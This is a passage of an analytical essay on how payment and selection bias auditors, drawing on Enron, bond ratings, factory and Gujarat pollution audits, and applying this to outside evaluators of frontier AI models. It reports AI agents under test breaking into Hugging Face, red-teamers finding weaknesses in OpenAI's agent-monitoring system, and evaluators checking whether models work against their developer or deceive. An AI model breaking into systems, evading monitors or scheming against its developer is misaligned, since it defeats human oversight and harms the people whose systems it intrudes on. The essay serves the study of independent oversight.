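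A fee that depends on the result is easier to detect than an auditor's hope of being rehired, which leaves no written record. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times in 2002, "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." He added that an auditor who goes along with everything could end up in jail.

Dependence on a client can be hard to see in a firm's total income. An evaluator might earn 5 percent of its revenue from Calder but have one team that works only for Calder. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of audit systems in several industries, reports clear precedents for audited firms compromising their auditors by choosing, paying or employing them.

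### How honest auditors can produce a biased report

Opinion shopping can mislead readers even if every evaluator is competent and honest. Suppose Heron gives harmful answers to 6 percent of dangerous requests. Evaluators test it with different samples, so each is equally likely to report a rate of 3, 6 or 9 percent. Each is right on average. Calder hires three of them and publishes only the lowest figure.

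The three reports can combine in 27 equally likely ways. At least one evaluator reports 3 percent in 19 of them. In seven, the lowest figure is 6 percent, and in the last one all three evaluators report 9 percent. The average published figure, in percent, is therefore

(19 × 3 + 7 × 6 + 1 × 9) / 27 = 4

Readers see a failure rate that is on average a third lower than the true one. If customers accept only models with a failure rate below 5 percent, a single evaluator would wrongly pass Heron one time in three. With three evaluators to choose from, Calder gets a pass about 70 percent of the time.

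Calder might do this because it sincerely believes that the other two evaluators graded too harshly. A reader of the published report could not correct for the bias without knowing that the other two reports existed. If Calder published all three, their results would again average 6 percent over many such cases.

Calder benefits from shopping because the evaluators' errors are independent. If all three used the same requests and grading, they would report the same figure, and Calder would gain nothing by hiring more than one. Developers therefore have more to gain from shopping while evaluators still design their own tests.

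A negligence rule would not stop this, because each evaluator took reasonable care and reported what it found. Calder's announcement might be misleading because it left out the other reports, but that would make Calder liable, not the evaluator.

The effect could also build up over time. If one evaluator is consistently strict, developers will stop hiring it, and the average report will become more lenient even though no evaluator has changed its standards. Part of Scholl's complaint about the pre-2008 rating agencies was that banks could switch agencies in this way.

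### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Standard & Poor's (S&P) once sold its bond ratings to investors. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done four years earlier. This gave researchers a rare chance to compare the same gatekeeper's judgements when investors paid and when issuers paid.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P rated the bonds lower than Moody's did before S&P switched to charging issuers, but the difference disappeared afterwards. If S&P's ratings had risen because companies had become safer, Moody's ratings of those bonds should have risen too.

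S&P's ratings rose by about 20 percent of a rating category on average, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a whole category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, an estimated saving of $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, which the 2012 journal version measures by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. If S&P had been too strict before and the higher ratings were more accurate, ratings should have risen for all kinds of bonds. Payment is therefore a more convincing explanation, although the study covers a single switch by one agency half a century ago. Jiang and colleagues mention two studies of more recent ratings of mortgage-backed securities that reached consistent results.

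Ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them, because an investor that already owns a bond benefits if the bond's rating goes up. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports evidence that such ratings can favour the paying investors' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who presumably notice a doubtful rating sooner.

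The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends letting credit rating agencies charge the issuers whose securities they rate. It points out that even among the mortgage securities of the 2008–2009 crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. This supports the order in which the agencies ranked the securities, but an agency can rank every security correctly and still rate them all too high.

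### Bias in people who are trying to be fair

S&P may have raised its ratings deliberately to attract business. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) tested whether people favour whoever hired them even when they are trying to be impartial.

In one experiment, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for a potential outside investor. There was no real client or fee. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time, and the second group 21 percent.

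These auditors had reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the cases had no agreed answer, so we cannot tell from the experiment which group was closer to the truth, and those working for the investor may have been too strict.

In the second experiment, the researchers put 112 people, mostly young adults, in groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each with an agent, bargained over a fictional company. The agents first advised their own side, then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of one made by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. This gave them a reason to be impartial, but the sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million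 on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

Some agents were paid a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 afterwards if the client chose to award it, which simulated the prospect of future business. The form of payment had no significant effect on the agents' private estimates, and agents on a fixed fee were biased too. This is weak evidence that large fees do no harm, because each payment group had only about nineteen agents and the sums were small.

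Payment affected the advice agents gave their clients. Only 17 percent of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation as it stood, compared with about half of the others. When they suggested a different price, it was even more favourable to the client two-thirds of the time.

Most agents knew that their role might have influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their private estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. A third experiment paid every agent $9 and varied how well they knew their clients. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased ($1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest), but the difference could have been due to chance.

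In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use their theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If the theory is right, liability will work less well than the economic model of care predicts, because an auditor who sincerely believes a generous finding does not expect to pay damages for it. Moore and colleagues add that legal penalties are distant and uncertain, while the auditor knows the client personally. Liability might still help by giving the auditor's firm a reason to assign a reviewer who has never met the client.

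### Who pays for factory audits

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Only weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a well-known standard for working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes the fire as an example of what can go wrong, though the case does not show that payment biased the audit.

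For better evidence, they analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company did all of them between 2004 and 2009, checking for violations such as child labour, pay below the minimum wage and blocked fire exits. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory instead of comparing good factories with bad ones.

Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations (an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5) when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand buying the goods did. They also reported 4 percent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may simply look for the same problems as last time.

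The researchers did not randomly assign who paid, and payment was only one of the control variables in their study of the auditors themselves. A factory might have started paying at about the time it improved. The researchers controlled for the number of earlier audits, and interviewees said that brands did not decide who paid based on a factory's violations. An earlier experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence that the source of payment matters.

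The 8 percent figure may understate the effect of letting a firm both choose and pay its auditor. The same company did the audits regardless of who paid, and few factories seem to have chosen it, so the comparison leaves out most opinion shopping. The figure also does not show how serious the missing violations were, because a locked exit and inadequate first-aid supplies each count as one violation.

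### Enron and the integrated audit

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000. According to a July 2002 U.S. Senate report, about $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting.

Andersen advised Enron on some transactions that it then had to audit. It billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships, which Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and about $1.3 million for work on four entities called the Raptors.

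The Raptors were supposed to hedge Enron's investments by covering its losses if they fell in value. But the Raptors' main asset was a claim on Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself instead of passing the risk to someone else. In one year it used them to hide almost $1 billion of losses. Andersen changed its mind about the accounting in September 2001. The next month Enron ended the arrangement and took a $710 million charge against its earnings, and by December it was bankrupt.

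Enron's directors saw Andersen's double role as an advantage. In what the company called "an integrated audit", Andersen was involved in the business every day and helped design its most complex deals. Experts who testified to the Senate condemned this arrangement because it left Andersen checking its own work. The head of Enron's audit committee told a senator that he had never known an auditor to admit being too close to management, and that "they would not last very long if they did that." In March 2001, Andersen had removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron audit at Enron's request.

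The business magazine *CFO* reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that consulting fees had made the firm less vigilant. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* quotes two accounting researchers, DeFond and Francis, who agreed that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the consulting was a source of Andersen's problems.

That goes too far, given that Andersen was paid to help build the structures it later approved. But the two researchers are right that the fees alone prove little. Andersen would have risked losing $25 million a year in audit fees even if it had sold Enron no advice. Bass's removal is better evidence of client pressure, and Enron could have made the same request of an auditor that did no consulting. The $52 million was probably a small part of the firm's income, but it would have mattered much more to the partners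 who worked on Enron.

### Studies that find little effect

Studies of thousands of companies have found much weaker evidence that consulting income makes auditors lenient than the Enron case might suggest. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors made more accounting adjustments that raised reported profits. The drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many such services to their audit clients, relied on this study. At least three later papers challenged its findings.

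*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. These warnings are a good test of independence because clients badly want to avoid them, since a warning can frighten lenders and so help cause the failure it predicts. If consulting fees bought leniency, auditors who earned more of them should have issued fewer warnings. The paper found no significant link between warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. It concluded that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing a client.

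*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* found no link with consulting fees either, but financially troubled manufacturers were more likely to receive a warning if they paid higher audit fees. If clients were buying good opinions, higher fees would be expected to bring fewer warnings. A likely reason for the result is that auditors do more work on a troubled company and charge more for it. Fees therefore partly reflect the client's condition, which makes their effect on the auditor hard to isolate.

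Consulting can also improve an audit, because someone who has worked on a company's taxes may know where its accounts are weak. *Determinants and consequences of auditor‐provided tax services*, a review of international research, reports that American studies support this idea, but results from other countries are mixed.

*Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* combined 42 studies and found a statistically significant but tiny correlation of 0.02 between high consulting fees and poorer financial reporting. The fees would account for only 0.04 percent of the variation in reporting quality. Of the fourteen studies that looked at auditors' opinions, eight pointed towards auditors being more independent when consulting fees were high. The most consistent finding was that investors put less trust in the reported profits of companies that paid their auditors high consulting fees,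 which is evidence of investors' beliefs rather than auditors' conduct.

### Why the results differ

The accounting studies mostly compare auditors that also sell their clients a lot of consulting with auditors that sell little. The client pays the audit fee in every case, so these studies do not test whether it matters who pays. If the two groups behave alike, consulting adds little to whatever bias the audit fee already creates. The studies of S&P and the factories did compare different payers, and both found a difference.

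Bias was also easier to measure in the studies of bond ratings and factory audits. Jiang and colleagues could compare S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bond, and Short and colleagues could compare different audits of the same factory. Accounting researchers rarely know what an unbiased auditor would have concluded, so they use indirect signs such as unusual adjustments to profits. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* warns, citing DeFond and colleagues, that these measures may be too weak to detect bias. *External Audit Quality* (2025), a recent review, still calls audit quality a contested concept, although it finds that research consistently associates quality with the auditor's independence and size.

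Most of the studies measure consulting income as a share of total fees, which has a similar weakness. Enron's share was 52 percent, but a small company that paid $27,000 for consulting and $25,000 for its audit would have the same share, and its auditor would lose far less by upsetting it. Averages over thousands of mostly honest companies can also hide a few cases of severe pressure on the auditor.

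Part of the difference is probably real. If a company fails months after its auditor found nothing wrong, everyone can see the mistake and investors have a reason to sue. Auditors may therefore resist pressure over going-concern opinions and give in on smaller matters. A missed violation in a factory usually stays hidden unless there is an accident, and a bond with a slightly generous rating will probably be repaid anyway. In Moore and colleagues' first experiment, the auditors favoured the company in cases that the researchers chose because the rules were unclear.

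Even a visible failure may cost an auditor little. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of only $745,000.

AI evaluators are currently more like factory auditors than the accountants DeFond and colleagues studied. They often design their own tests, outsiders rarely have the access to repeat them, and a lenient report may never be connected to any harm. The threat of lawsuits may have kept those accountants independent, but it is much weaker for AI evaluators because most people who rely on their reports would struggle to sue them.

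## Who pays, chooses and edits the evaluators of frontier AI models

As of late 2026, developers and evaluators mostly use private contracts to decide who does an evaluation, what the evaluator sees and what it may publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems.

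In private, the companies asked for more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Ideas for preventing this included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

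Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. That practice may still give it wide control over reports, because almost everything an evaluator sees inside a developer is confidential.

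### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms for outside evaluators on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the top tier also get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

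METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. If METR objects, readers at least know to be careful with that part of the report.

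SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it means SecureBio is writing its review while Anthropic decides whether to move SecureBio to a higher tier. If SecureBio found a serious problem and Anthropic refused approval, the public might never hear about it.

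Anthropic also said that an evaluator of the most advanced models should have expertise, financial and operational independence from the developer, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Independence rules out owning the developer's shares or taking its money, for example, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR comes close to meeting all four conditions, but SecureBio's need for approval conflicts with the fourth.

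Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The two are similar in the access they give, but a bank does not choose its examiner and cannot end the examination, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and presumably could ask it to leave.

### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator a month earlier. Accenture's staff, through its specialist AI business Faculty, will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, check whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards.

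Anthropic pays its independent evaluator directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said in its announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither exists yet. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic, with the biggest deployment of its programming tool, Claude Code. A customer has some reason to want honest tests of a product it uses. But a consulting firm that has built much of its work around one product also has reason to hope that nobody finds serious problems with it, because a damaging report could embarrass Accenture in front of its clients. Anthropic's direct payment is hard to reconcile with its condition that evaluators be financially independent.

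In September, the two companies were still working out what Accenture's evaluators could see and how they would report. Anthropic later said that its partnerships with organizations other than METR were at an early stage and came with more limited access and publication rights.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside a model as it works. The first assessments under these agreements cover models during training and internal use at OpenAI, so they are not strictly pre-release audits, though a problem found in training could affect a later release.

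Apollo's job is the closest to an audit of claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the four claims that it will check:

1. Training did not reward models for working against their developer.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including a list of questions they could not assess. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion. It cannot ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

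Apollo faces a stricter rule on what employees tell it. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at Calder tells the evaluator that the safety committee approved Heron before seeing the test results. Under this rule, the evaluator could publish that if it found the dated minutes. If it had only the engineer's word, it would have to ask Calder to confirm something that makes Calder look bad. If Calder refused, the evaluator could report that Calder had refused and explain how this limited the findings, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

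Such a rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeat gossip. But it also protects the company from evidence that documents don't contain.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see saved versions of the model, records of its attempts and the output of OpenAI's monitoring. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring itself. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit Transluce, describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

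Goodfire, by contrast, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work for OpenAI. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator whose owners might sell it to the developer has more at stake than its next fee, although Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it values its independence.

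### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and technical documents. This is far more than SecureBio had during its four days with Astra, though it is still hard to call it employee-like access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an outsider might learn what staff worry about. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint may well keep quiet.

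OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its complaints rest on terms that the parties published. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

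Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its obligations under the White House Accord, which requires less than Altman pledged, and did not mention his pledge. This shortfall will matter less if the pilot leads to broader access in 2027.

### The terms side by side

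| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses | Access | Publication and redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Six staff, with tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | METR decides. Anthropic can redact only set categories, and METR can object publicly. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
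| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's. Anthropic reserves the right to approve new firms' reports. |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI, which also picks the staff Apollo can interview | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and records | Two public reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, and Apollo can explain the effect. |
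| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI | One large training run | OpenAI's stated practice is to redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear, though Transluce's policy records no paid evaluations so far | OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Transluce expects to publish. OpenAI's usual practice on redactions applies. |
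| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The developer chose the evaluator in every row, but evaluators' freedom to publish varies, and the same evaluator can have different rights at different companies.

Google, Meta and xAI have also signed the White House Accord. METR has worked with Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic on pilot risk assessments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose before it wrote the public report. According to METR's *Featured Research*, xAI has also given METR access to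 its models and free use of them.

### Why refusing fees does not end dependence

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, so no single developer could bankrupt it by cancelling a contract. According to METR, it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Commission's AI Office, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

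This removes some of the ways a developer's money can bias a report. METR receives no audit fee and earns no bonus for a favourable finding. But it can still lose its access, without which it cannot do this kind of work, however much money it has.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms on which they worked.

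The evaluators took no payment. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. It also set the range of dates they could investigate and decided which records to give them. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a fuller set, which they could not have bought elsewhere. They say this greatly improved the report.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

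In a footnote, Wijk and his colleagues disclose a conflict of interest that few auditors admit in their own reports. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

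The researchers were partly trying to serve the public, which would learn less if companies stopped asking for investigations. But softening a sentence to protect future access makes a report less candid, whether that access would bring in fees or knowledge.

#### Free computing

The researchers also used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, which they needed to analyse more than a thousand very long records. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost about the same amount. The credits were worth less to METR than cash because it cannot pay salaries with them, and they probably cost OpenAI less than the listed price.

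METR could have paid for the credits itself, since the sum was about half of one percent of the commitments it had just raised. A small evaluator with a budget of $2 million could not easily have done so, and free credits would make it depend on the developer almost as much as a fee would.

#### Donors with shares

According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce does not accept money that would give a funder editorial control. The policy allows paid evaluations, but Transluce had done none when it last updated the policy.

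Even a donor who never asks for anything can create a conflict. Suppose that the Anthropic employees who give to Transluce, its largest known group of donors, hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares and give in proportion to their wealth. If those shares lost half their value, Transluce would lose 16 percent of its revenue. It would have a small financial reason to go easy on Anthropic and to be harsh on OpenAI, a competitor. Nothing suggests that Transluce has done either. With the percentages, readers can at least judge the conflict for themselves, which they could not do if an evaluator said only that no AI company funds it.

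METR's ban on donations from AI companies' employees avoids the most obvious conflict of interest among donors. It is harder for any evaluator to find rich donors who care about AI but have no investments that depend on it.

#### A small pool of experts

Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small pool of people. In a post about fundraising, Elizabeth Barnes of METR writes that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier AI companies, where pay has risen steeply. She concedes that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." Researchers at an evaluator may hope for jobs at the developer, and they may also have friends on the team whose work they are reviewing.

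OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods, which can limit direct moves between OpenAI and its assessors. Such limits have drawbacks in a field this small. If evaluators working at OpenAI could not also work at Anthropic at the same time, a restriction the companies discussed, METR would need a separate qualified team for each. That would protect trade secrets, but it could also keep evaluators from noticing that a practice they accepted at one company was much weaker than the practice at another.

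### When an evaluator was blunt

Evaluators that depend on a developer for access sometimes still criticise its work. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic report which argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states in its summary that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the argument without finding that the risk was high. In its notice of the review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

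Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator, and METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. Anthropic's decision to give METR this access suggests that it was not looking for a flattering evaluator.

This is good evidence about METR, and some evidence about Anthropic, but it may not apply to less prominent evaluators. METR is well known, so dropping it after a critical review would have attracted attention, and it had other developers to study and donors to support it. If a developer quietly stopped inviting a five-person firm, few outsiders would notice. A critical review of an argument also does a developer less harm than a finding that delays a product.

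The terms of another METR project were less favourable to readers. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than two months after the work ended. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

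Some secrecy was sensible, because attackers could have used a full account to avoid the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Readers also could not tell how much was missing from the summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

### Standards that evaluators have written

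Evaluators have begun to agree on terms among themselves, which makes it harder for a developer to find one that will accept much weaker terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, requires evaluators, among other things, to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy that covers their independent evaluations. Transluce wrote its own policy to be consistent with the standard.

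That requirement is to have and follow a policy, so two evaluators could meet it with very different rules. Transluce accepts donations from AI companies' employees and reports the percentages, while METR refuses them. Readers still have to look up each evaluator's policy to learn what "independent" means for that evaluator.

METR proposed more demanding terms on October 14, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Ideally, independent researchers would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

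OpenAI's November terms meet only part of this. Apollo can disclose what it could not assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which partly meets METR's request for openness. But interviews are hardly private if OpenAI chooses who takes part and must confirm what they said before Apollo can publish it. Anthropic's terms for METR come closer, particularly on staff and redactions, although the models' architecture is off limits.

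AEF-1 and METR's proposals are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes them can hire an evaluator that has not adopted them. Their main value for now may be that a court, a customer or a journalist can compare an evaluator's actual terms with what others in its field consider the minimum.

### HireVue and the client's summary

A developer that cannot edit a report can still control how most people hear about it. In an early example, HireVue, an American company that sells software for assessing job applicants, hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to examine one use of its software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias.

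The announcement made the approval seem much broader than it was. Alex Engler, a policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, objected that the audit had left out the uses that worried critics most, such as the analysis of applicants' faces. HireVue announced at the same time that it was dropping facial analysis, so readers could easily have concluded that the auditor had examined it. The auditor's work may have been sound within its limits.

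The same thing could happen with the new assessments. An advertisement or sales pitch could reduce Transluce's six weeks on one set of OpenAI's tests to the phrase "independently assessed." METR can publicly contradict a misleading account of its work at Anthropic, provided it doesn't reveal redacted material. An evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier needs the company's approval to publish its findings, so if Anthropic exaggerated them, the evaluator might need Anthropic's permission to say what it had actually found.

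## Ways to separate the evaluator's income from the developer it audits

A developer can pay an evaluator, choose it, and decide whether to invite it back. A reform may remove only one of these powers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best test of removing all three, which changed how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat got their pollution auditors.

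### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. In the ordinary system, the plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could disqualify auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

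The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
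4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for soot and other particles in smoke, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms.

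Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the fall, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The regulator's pattern of penalties probably explains this. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over, it did so in under 10 percent. Honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that risked these penalties, and a developer that can release a model despite a critical report has less to fear from one.

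Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so they could not tell how much each contributed. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If fees were fixed but auditors were not assigned, a plant could still look for a lenient one. If auditors were assigned but there were no repeat checks, a plant could bribe its auditor. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. But accuracy pay began for every auditor in the scheme at once, so something else might have caused the jump. The experiment therefore does not show that changing who pays is enough.

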